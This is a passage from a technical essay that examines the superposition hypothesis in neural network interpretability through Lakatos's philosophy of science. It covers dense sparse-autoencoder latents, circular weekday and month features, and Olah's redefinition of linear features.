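where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, t is 0.4. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.2, whose whole part holds a coarse version of x and whose remainder is y. They suspected that networks rarely use such codes, because they are hard to learn and the network must unpack them before doing most of its computation. But they added that researchers could still treat the direction that carries t as an ordinary feature direction and work out the packing separately. If that move is always available, additivity can fail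 only in combination with a commitment about what the features are.

### Five auxiliary assumptions

The core becomes testable on trained networks and SAEs when researchers add assumptions like the five below.

| Assumption | Source | Prediction together with the core | Status at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are one-dimensional | Definition of linearity in Elhage and colleagues | Each feature has one direction, and only its strength varies | Asserted, with a promise to discuss exceptions |
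| Features are sparse | Elhage and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues | An accurate SAE needs few latents per token, and each latent is rarely active | Assumed of many features in 2022, asserted in 2023 |
| Placement matters only through interference | Loss function in Elhage and colleagues | Frequency, importance and co-occurrence explain how directions are arranged, and meaning adds nothing | Used, with doubts about the geometry |
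| Reconstruction error shrinks towards noise as dictionaries grow | Use of SAEs by Templeton and colleagues | The error of a wide enough SAE contains no further structure | Used without being stated |
| The inventory of features does not depend on the dictionary | Goal of listing all features in Elhage and colleagues, "true features" in Bricken and colleagues | Wider SAEs eventually stop finding new features, and separate SAEs agree | Used in 2022, stated as a conjecture in 2023 |

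The sparsity assumption hardened over time. In 2022 it was one of three "major assumptions" behind the toy model's synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said only that many natural features seem sparse. Bricken and colleagues treated it as a consequence of the hypothesis, on the grounds that superposition works only if features are sparse. The 2022 paper shows how much depends on this. Using results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, it derives a minimum width for a toy network that recovers its features accurately. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number of dimensions m must be at least

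m ≥ c·n·p·ln(1/p),

for some constant c. Lowering p from one in ten to one in a thousand therefore raises the maximum number of features in a layer of fixed width about 33-fold.

The assumption about placement follows from the toy model's loss, which depends on the feature directions only through their inner products. If all features are independent, equally frequent and equally important, exchanging the directions and offsets of any two leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the features mean. Placing "Tuesday" between "Monday" and "Wednesday" would not reduce the loss. Co-occurrence does affect placement, and the toy networks often gave perpendicular directions to features that occur together, but this is still a way of limiting interference. From the start, Elhage and colleagues called some of the geometry "too elegant to be true" and thought it much less likely than superposition itself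 to carry over to real networks. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay written at the research organisation Apollo Research, makes the assumption explicit by rejecting it, and argues that the locations of feature directions contain structure that superposition leaves out.

The assumption about reconstruction error is implicit in the practice of improving SAEs by making them larger. Templeton and colleagues found that training loss fell roughly as a power law as they spent more computation, and their SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. They said openly that their set of features was incomplete. Suppose the error of an SAE with N latents follows

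E(N) = E∞ + aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are positive constants and E∞ is what remains at unlimited width. A steady fall over the widths that researchers have tried shows that the second term is still large. It does not show whether E∞ is noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. Even on the 2022 picture, the error at any finite width would contain features, since Elhage and colleagues often imagined an infinite number of features with importance falling towards zero. Shi and colleagues, writing in 2026, leave the question open by defining the residual of the additive model as "unmodeled structure or noise".

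The idea of a fixed inventory of features comes from the programme's purpose. Elhage and colleagues called any method that can list all of a network's features a "solution to superposition", and hoped such a list would help show that a model will never behave in certain harmful ways. This requires that a complete list exists. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge relied on the same idea in a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. They generated artificial data from known features and trained an SAE that recovered them almost exactly. They also tried to infer the number of features, for instance by comparing SAEs of different sizes, and found signs that this might work on real networks. Their early attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

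Bricken and colleagues tested a related prediction, that different networks should yield the same features. They trained SAEs of equal width on two one-layer language models that differed only in their random starting point. For a typical latent, the closest match in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They noted that one would expect such agreement if networks literally represented a finite, discrete set of features. But because the two SAEs had the same width, the comparison does not show that the set of features is independent of width.

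### Early hedges about manifolds and splitting

Giving up an assumption is a retreat only if researchers had committed to it. The early papers qualify two of the five assumptions, which bears on whether researchers had committed to those two.

The first concerns feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces of activations on which position carries meaning, such as a circle for the days of the week. The 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mentions the idea that features are multidimensional manifolds and refers readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", which never appeared. Bricken and colleagues later speculated about feature manifolds. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) acknowledges their speculation and prompted a clarification from Olah in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He admitted that the team had promised to explain how its definition could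 cover such features and had failed to publish the explanation.

One-dimensionality was therefore never an unconditional claim, and Olah did not reverse the programme's stated position when he redefined linearity to admit multidimensional features. But the hedge should not count as a prediction, because nobody in 2022 said which features would be multidimensional, what shapes they would form or how to find them. The hedge also weakened the original claim, because "features are one-dimensional, with exceptions to be explained later" rules out much less than "features are one-dimensional". It is inconsistent to credit the programme with foresight for the hedge and also with a bold prediction for the unhedged claim.

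In 2022, Elhage and colleagues warned that it would be hard to know how many features to look for, but they had no SAE results to explain. A year later, Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for what they saw when they widened their dictionaries, which was that several latents took the place of one. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while their SAE with 4,096 had three. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters of similar directions, and a narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific latents.

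This conjecture arrived together with the observation it explains, so the splitting they reported is not new evidence for it, even on Zahar's account. It does imply, however, that splitting should eventually end at the idealised set as dictionaries grow. On the placement assumption, Bricken and colleagues suggested that the toy theory was missing something important because it had neglected features that are highly correlated or have similar effects on the output. A commenter on the Apollo essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* agreed that the basic picture of independent, nearly perpendicular directions was wrong, and pointed out that Anthropic had already discussed this in 2023. By then the company's researchers had publicly qualified the assumption, though they had not replaced it with a worked-out theory.

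### A different core gives a different verdict

The division into core and auxiliary assumptions is the analyst's, and researchers divide them differently. Templeton and colleagues treat linearity and superposition as separate hypotheses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists them as two of the field's four core hypotheses. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the assumptions behind SAE research, also describes two key theories, the first of which is linearity. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author adds that linearity is logically independent of monosemanticity, the assumption that each part of a representation stands for one interpretable feature. A network could satisfy monosemanticity in a format more complicated than a sum.

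An experiment on the board game Othello shows why the choice matters. Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the toy-model paper, and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves from a game's previous moves. A probe with a hidden layer could read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Changing the activations until the probe indicated a different board made the model predict moves that were legal on that board. But linear probes failed, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Olah argued that the representation might still be linear with a different set of features. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, separately had the same idea and tested it, as Nanda describes in a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The model plays both sides, and a linear probe succeeded when Nanda labelled the pieces "mine" and "the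 opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". Editing the activations along the probe's directions again changed the model's moves.

The relabelling matters because it can affect whether a linear probe succeeds. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black exactly when st = +1. If the four combinations of s and t are equally common, the product st has no correlation with either s or t. A linear probe that reads only s and t can then do no better than guess the colour, while a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

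Suppose first that linearity is part of the core. The failed probes then threatened the core, and Olah protected it by changing an auxiliary assumption about which features the model represents. The change implied, against the evidence at the time, that a linear probe with different labels would work, and Nanda confirmed this. The revision was progressive, and the superposition programme gets credit for it. Nanda considered the result notable because the hypothesis had faced a "genuine risk of falsification".

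If the core is only the claim that features outnumber dimensions, and linearity is auxiliary, then the core passed no test in this same history. The failed probes did not threaten it, since researchers could have given up linearity for this model and kept the claim about number. Nanda's result confirms linearity but does not support the core, because a linear probe can succeed whether or not a network has more features than dimensions.

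Accepting multidimensional features in 2024 changed the core of the superposition hypothesis if the core includes linearity as defined in 2022, which gave every feature a single direction. If the core requires only that representations add together, it stayed the same.

An analyst who defines the core as whatever researchers went on to keep will always find that the core survived. The evidence for including additivity does not depend on hindsight, because additivity was already part of the definition of linearity in 2022. The evidence for leaving out one-dimensionality is weaker and consists of a missing appendix, Olah's 2024 statement and researchers' later practice. For example, Goodfire, an interpretability company, decomposes activations into subspaces that can hold multidimensional shapes, but still starts from a toy model of "manifolds in superposition". The choice of core determines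 which claim gets the credit or blame for a result, and whether the programme counts as changed or replaced. It does not affect whether a given revision led to a new prediction or whether an experiment confirmed that prediction.

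## Features that are active most of the time

Sharing dimensions reduces a network's error only if the features that share them are rarely active together. In the two-feature example, sharing no longer reduced the error once each feature was active more than a third of the time. Yet SAEs trained on language models regularly contain dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens.

The superposition hypothesis allows dense features. In the toy model, the network either gave an always-active feature its own perpendicular direction or did not represent it. Dense latents conflict with the auxiliary assumption that features are sparse, but only if the latents correspond to features of the network, which researchers have disagreed about.

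### How many latents are dense

A latent usually counts as high-frequency if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE and compared it with TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. A JumpReLU latent is zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and then equals that input. TopK SAEs keep only the K strongest latents on each token, and Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents above the 10 per cent cutoff than Gated SAEs, but when the paper lowered the cutoff to 1 per cent, Gated SAEs had at least as many as JumpReLU SAEs. In every SAE, fewer than 0.06 per cent of latents (about 79) were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

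Figures in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 105 of the 16,384 latents in an SAE trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense, or about 0.6 per cent. Each of these is active on more than one token in ten, so on average more than ten of them are active on any given token.

Some of these features recur from one SAE to the next. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest latents in various SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, and found that the two most often active were always the same. One was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and grew stronger later in the text. The other was active on about 35 per cent and was stronger near the beginning.

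### Penalties on frequency

Many researchers first thought dense latents were a training fault. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that its team had often assumed they were noise or background activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported that the ten densest latents often included two with almost exactly opposite directions. It conjectured that such pairs were a symptom of "optimization failure", in which one latent cancels spurious activity in the other.

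The number of dense latents depends on how researchers train the SAE. In February 2024, Anthropic's team described on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a penalty of (A/B)tanh(Bx) on a latent of strength x. It pushes weak latents towards zero as hard as the usual penalty but hardly affects strong ones. SAEs trained this way reconstructed activations better with the same number of active latents, often by a wide margin, but they also had many more high-frequency latents, which made the SAEs much harder to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which also don't penalize latents for being strong, have more very dense latents than Gated SAEs, which do. This supports the view that the choice of penalty causes dense latents, but the improved reconstruction suggests that these latents were capturing something present in the activations.

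In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a penalty aimed directly at dense latents. A JumpReLU SAE normally pays a fixed price for each active latent. If latent i is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, the average penalty is proportional to Σ pᵢ. One latent active on 40 per cent of tokens then costs the same as forty latents active on 1 per cent each. The team added a quadratic term, so that up to constants the penalty became

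Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀),

where p₀ is the frequency at which the extra charge equals the ordinary one. With p₀ = 0.1, the dense latent costs 0.4 × 5 = 2, while the forty sparse ones together cost 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and changed the rest of the frequency distribution little. At a given number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. They also measured how well a language model could predict each latent's activity from a written explanation. The scores showed no clear pattern when averaged equally over latents. When weighted by frequency, they tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the standard one, although Gated SAEs scored best when few latents were active.

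The arithmetic also shows that the penalty rewards an SAE for dividing one dense latent into many sparse ones, whether or not the network makes that division. Smith and colleagues raised this concern themselves and doubted whether researchers should remove dense latents at all. In a discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader called the penalty ad hoc because the usual penalty relates to the description length of the activations, while nothing comparable explains why the spread of frequencies should matter. One author answered that a training method may be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do. In Lakatos's terms, the complaint was that the penalty is ad hoc₃, meaning that it does what its designers intended but does not follow from the programme's plan.

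### Removing the dense subspace

The main case for the opposite view comes from Sun and colleagues, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who also worked on the frequency penalty. They argue that dense latents reflect directions in the model that really are dense. To test this, they took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If SAE training produced dense latents from any data, they should have come back, but the new SAE learned almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

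This is strong evidence against the idea that SAEs create dense latents regardless of the data. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The control matched the number of latents, but dense latents are active far more often, so the two deletions probably removed very different amounts of activity. An SAE would also lose its dense latents if the deleted subspace contained dense variation with no meaningful directions in it.

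An earlier version of the work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents. Sun and colleagues accept that their dense latents may span the same subspace as the model's true dense directions without matching the individual directions. The experiment therefore supports the existence of a dense subspace, but not the claim that each dense latent is a feature.

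### Opposite pairs

Dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. For each latent i, Sun and colleagues calculated

sᵢ = max cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), taken over every latent j other than i,

where e and d are the latents' encoder and decoder vectors. The score approaches 1 when some other latent is nearly opposite in both. Near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 per cent of tokens. The trend also held in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma 2 2B and in TopK SAEs.

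In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives such pairs from the training objective for data that vary along a single line. To see why they arise, let s be the position on the line, and suppose the penalty is weak enough that the SAE reconstructs s almost exactly. Latents cannot be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for values above its fixed offset a and another, with the opposite direction, for values below it. The total penalty is proportional to the average of |s − a|, which is smallest when a is the median of s. If s is zero more than half the time and positive otherwise, the median is zero and one latent is enough. If s is zero less than half the time, the median lies inside the range of s, and the SAE needs two opposite latents, each active on up to half of the tokens.

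On this account, the pairing is an artefact of the SAE, while the density comes from the data. This explanation also fits the finding that pairing is strongest among the most active latents. The derivation has no free parameter that Dorrell could have adjusted to produce pairs, so on Worrall's view the pairs support the derivation even though they were already known. However, they support a theory of SAEs, not the superposition hypothesis.

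If latents could be negative, one latent would be enough for each line. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with signed latents at three sites in each of two language models. At three of the six sites, SAEs with 16,384 signed latents reconstructed activations at least as well as Gated SAEs with 32,768 latents. At the other three, their R² was at most 0.025 lower. The comparison covers all latents, so it does not isolate dense ones. In a blinded check, the two signs of a latent rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low".

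### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | Test | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text at all depths |
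| Context binding | More than 75 per cent of the changes that steering makes to the model's topic are in the intended direction | Mainly middle layers |
| Entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the output | 40 per cent of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Output letters | Of the 100 tokens that it promotes or suppresses most, at least 90 start with the same character | 20 per cent of dense latents at layer 25 |
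| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the latent's activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Mainly early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | One opposite pair, usually with no clear meaning |

The context-binding latents are the strangest, because they stay active over long stretches of text but their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. A pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and had a second language model judge whether the text it then produced resembled passages on which that latent had been active. For the 11 pairs that responded best, 2 to 5 per cent of the judgements were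 unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is current, although the researchers cannot rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has identified.

If the meaning really does change, the problem concerns decomposability as well as sparsity. The 2022 definition of a decomposable representation requires features whose meanings do not depend on one another's values, and a direction that means "casino" or "healthcare" depending on the rest of the activation does not meet that requirement.

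The entropy latents lie along directions that barely affect the model's scores for the next token. They can still affect its certainty, because the model rescales each activation by its overall size before computing those scores. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. Some other latents in this class had a negligible effect.

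At layer 25, 114 latents pass the test for output letters, but only 21 of them are dense. The dense ones promote or suppress tokens that begin with a given letter, while many of the sparse ones respond to longer beginnings such as "br" or "cur". Whether a latent is dense can therefore depend on how finely the dictionary divides a property.

These classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for illustration. Only the evidence on context binding and entropy includes interventions on the model. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier abstract, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance, but the full paper found this only for the pair on the first principal component.

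Anthropic examined the ten densest features in a 30-million-feature transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what a network's layers compute. It found plausible interpretations for six, many of which involved grammar or the division of text into tokens. The team was surprised that dense features remained in such a large dictionary, because it would have expected them to split into sparser features.

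The dense subspace also persists across layers. Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The dense subspaces of layers 0 to 4 largely overlap, as do those of layers 10 to 22, while those of the last few layers differ from both groups. Subspaces of randomly chosen sparse latents from different layers are almost perpendicular. Since each layer had its own SAE, the overlap between dense subspaces is hard to explain as training noise.

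### Dense variation without sparse features

A third possibility is that part of the activation is dense and has no sparse description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a simple model of how an SAE would treat such a part. The activation is

h = av₁ + bg,

where v₁ is a fixed direction and g is Gaussian noise spread evenly over k − 1 other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of 1. Each coordinate of bg has a typical size of b/√(k − 1). If a = b = 1 and k = 401, this is 0.05. Latents that activate only above 0.2 would capture the v₁ part and miss almost all of the noise, although both parts have the same average squared length. The missing part would then appear in the reconstruction error instead of in dense latents.

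Dense variation confined to a few directions would have larger coordinates, and an SAE could represent it with dense latents. If that variation were Gaussian noise of equal size in each of those directions, it would have no preferred axes, so SAEs trained from different starting points would learn different ones. This could explain why the dense subspace is stable while its individual latents are not, and why so many of them have no clear meaning. It cannot explain every dense latent, because some track position or affect entropy. Sun and colleagues add that others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

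### The revisions and their predictions

The first two of the four questions have the same answers for all three responses. The core and the sparsity assumption predicted that each latent would rarely be active, and researchers observed dozens that were not. The responses differ on the other two questions.

| Response | Assumption changed | New prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Training artefact | The usual SAE penalties lead to the network's features | A frequency penalty removes dense latents at little cost: confirmed, but splitting could explain it |
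| Real dense features | All features are sparse | Dense latents do not return once their subspace is gone: confirmed at one layer of one model |
| Dense part with no sparse description | The whole activation is a sparse sum | Reconstruction error contains dense structure: a matter for studies of that error |

The second revision led to a successful prediction, but the core of the superposition hypothesis contributed little to it. The same prediction follows from any theory in which activations contain a dense subspace, including one in which features never outnumber dimensions.

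A more distinctive prediction of superposition is that dense latents, if they are real features, should be closer to perpendicular to the sparse latents than the sparse latents are to one another. A dense feature j interferes with the reading of a sparse feature i whenever j is active. If features have similar strengths, the average squared interference is proportional to pⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², the frequency of j times the squared overlap between the two directions. For the same overlap, a feature active on 40 per cent of tokens causes 400 times as much squared interference as one active on 0.1 per cent. To cause the same amount, it would need an overlap 20 times smaller. This agrees with the toy model's pentagon, in which the other directions moved away from a feature as it became more frequent.

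A test needs to compare the overlap between sparse and dense directions with chance, because almost any two directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. One could measure what fraction of each sparse direction's squared length lies in the subspace spanned by the dense latents. If that subspace has 50 dimensions, chance alone gives 50/2,000, or 2.5 per cent, and the superposition hypothesis predicts much less. Measuring against the whole subspace also helps because individual dense latents may not line up with the model's own directions.

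Three published measurements come close to this test, but none compares dense latents with sparse ones:

- Sun and colleagues report each latent's closest match, which for most dense latents is their opposite.
- *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found more overlap among an SAE's directions without a penalty on overlap than with one, and concluded that features do not become orthogonal by themselves. It pooled features of all frequencies.
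- Anthropic found cosines of about 0.5 between the dense transcoder features for content words, newlines and commas. At first sight this contradicts the toy model, but these features presumably seldom share a token, and Anthropic sees no reason why transcoders and SAEs should have the same geometry.

The revised assumption that most features are sparse rules out little without a limit on how many can be dense. The roughly 105 dense latents at layer 25 span at most about 105 of more than 2,000 dimensions, so each could have its own dimension and most of the space would still be left for sparse features to share.

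The sparsity assumption would be in serious trouble if this dense part turned out to be large. The clearest evidence would be a dense subspace that approached the full width of the layer as SAEs improved and that the model's predictions mainly depended on, since this would leave little room for superposition. The assumption would also be threatened if a decoder could accurately recover independent dense features that outnumber their dimensions and are often active together. That result would leave the core claim intact but refute the view that superposition works only if features are sparse. A frequency penalty cannot settle either question, because it lowers the number of dense latents whether or not the network has dense features.

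## Circular features and the redefinition of a feature

In the 2022 definition of a linear representation, each feature has a single direction, and only its strength can vary. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, so these features do not fit the definition. The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The longer title reflects a discussion with other researchers, including Chris Olah, about whether a feature with several dimensions can still be linear.

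### When two dimensions belong to one feature

Anyone can pair two unrelated features and call the result two-dimensional, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for dimensions that belong together. They define a feature as a function that assigns a short list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

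- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place name might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap in the space, and in one of them b is always zero. This would be true of dog breeds if the model gave each breed its own direction and only one breed was present at a time.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this. The second condition also fails, because any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have zero probability.

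Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon, however, form a reducible feature on a strict reading, because a line through two corners carries two sevenths of the probability, which satisfies the second condition. Real activations never satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. One index is the smallest dependence between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. They noted that a continuous circle would do better on the second index than separate clusters, but they did not require continuity.

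With this definition, they proposed a new version of the superposition hypothesis, in which the activation is

h = Σ Vᵢfᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and there are far more of them than dimensions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the exponent they guarantee shrinks with the square of each feature's dimension.

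They also pointed out that a multidimensional feature can always be written as a sum of lower-dimensional ones. For example, the weekday circle is the sum of two perpendicular directions with strengths cos θ and sin θ, if strengths can be negative. The circles are therefore consistent with the additive formula, but not with the idea that every term in it is a meaningful unit, since neither cos θ nor sin θ means anything by itself.

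### The search for circles

Engels and colleagues had reason to expect SAEs to reveal circular features. Two latents can span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE does better with many latents that point to different places on the circle, with only a few active at a time. In a test on artificial circular data, an SAE with two latents used both on every input, while one with ten spread them around the circle. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so grouping latents by direction should collect those that share a circle.

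In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from the latents of each cluster they examined and looked at the directions of greatest variation. Among roughly 500 clusters inspected by eye, they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a score that combined the two indices, and several clusters without an obvious meaning scored higher.

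The search found fewer such features in Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI. An SAE with 65,536 latents gave about 2,700 clusters, and Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them. Only two, the days and the months, looked clearly interesting and irreducible. The researchers could not say why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some clusters, the clustering may have missed some features, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or few may exist. The low rate is a reason not to treat the two circles as typical, though it does not show that such features are rare.

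### Arithmetic on weekdays and months

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven starting days and seven intervals give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve of each give 144 month prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

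The researchers then changed the starting day inside the model. They fitted a linear probe that reads a position on the circle from the five directions in which the activations vary most. They replaced that position with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model uses only the circle to represent the day, its answer should change to the correct one for the new day. They tried every other day or month on every prompt, for a total of 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions.

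In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's log probability minus the new answer's averaged −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the old one. The plane from clustering SAE directions gave −2.01, which made the new answer about 7.5 times as probable. The SAE's plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, or about 10 times as probable, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 left the two answers about equally probable.

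These interventions show that the circle is enough to set the model's starting day, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. Engels and colleagues nevertheless called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

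The evidence comes from moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a month prompt at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month prompts into addition prompts produced the expected number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The circle was present throughout at the token for the starting month, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

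This result is consistent with multidimensional features, because the addition itself uses circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. But in this model, the weekday and month circles supply the input and help express the output of a calculation that happens elsewhere.

### Olah's redefinition

Olah's reply appeared in Anthropic's July 2024 collection of research notes. It took the place of the missing 2022 appendix on multidimensional features. The 2022 definition, he wrote, conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

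- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their contributions add up.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is present more strongly, its contribution is multiplied by a larger number.

A feature's contribution can be written as r·g(θ), where r is its intensity, θ is its value and g(θ) is the vector for that value. In a one-dimensional feature, g(θ) is the same vector for every θ. For the days of the week, θ could be a position on the circle, and g(θ) would trace the circle as θ changed.

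Scaling restricts the shapes such a feature can have. Changing r while θ stays fixed moves the activation along a ray from the origin, apart from a constant offset, and the activation's meaning must stay the same along that ray. The meaning can therefore change only if the direction changes, and the whole circle must shrink towards a point as the feature fades. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description. Engels and colleagues found that each cluster varied most along a direction representing an intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the points lay on something like a cone.

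Addition restricts how a feature's subspace relates to those of other features. It works if the subspaces are perpendicular or nearly so, although Olah noted that this is not strictly necessary. He also considered requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but he was unsure how to formulate the requirement or whether it belonged in the definition.

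Older evidence for linearity still counts because a fixed meaning has a single direction, or ray, even if it is one point on a larger shape. A probe for "Tuesday", or for one of the Othello squares that Neel Nanda studied, tests one fixed meaning, not whether features are one-dimensional.

Olah argued that definitions should change as understanding improves, and he did not expect his own to last. He recommended Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Its main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A mathematician can declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A better response is to find the step in the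 proof that fails for the hollow cube and add that step to the theorem as a condition.

Olah accepted circles as features, so this was not monster-barring. He separated two assumptions that the old definition had combined and asked which of them interpretability work depended on, which resembles the better response to a counterexample. But unlike a mathematical theorem, which needs only a proof, an empirical hypothesis must also make predictions that could prove false. The new definition keeps addition and scaling from the 2022 definition and drops a restriction, so by itself it makes no new predictions.

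### Meaning stored as magnitude

The new definition still rules out a model in which one direction carries several meanings distinguished only by length, because scaling would then change the meaning. A month after Olah's reply, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, reported such a case and cited his distinction. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running activation, to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them.

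The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, stored each token at a different order of magnitude according to its position. In simplified form, the activation for token A followed by token B might be

h = e(A) + 0.1·e(B),

where e(A) is a vector for the token. The contributions still add up, but the factor of 0.1 gives the token's place in the sequence and not its intensity. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion representations", because one has to remove the largest layer to read the next.

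They tested this by trying to replace one stored token with another. In the smallest networks, the replacement never worked when they assumed that each position had its own subspace, but it worked 83 to 87 per cent of the time when they assumed that positions differed in magnitude. In networks with 512 or 1,024 dimensions, replacements that assumed separate subspaces worked 91 to 100 per cent of the time.

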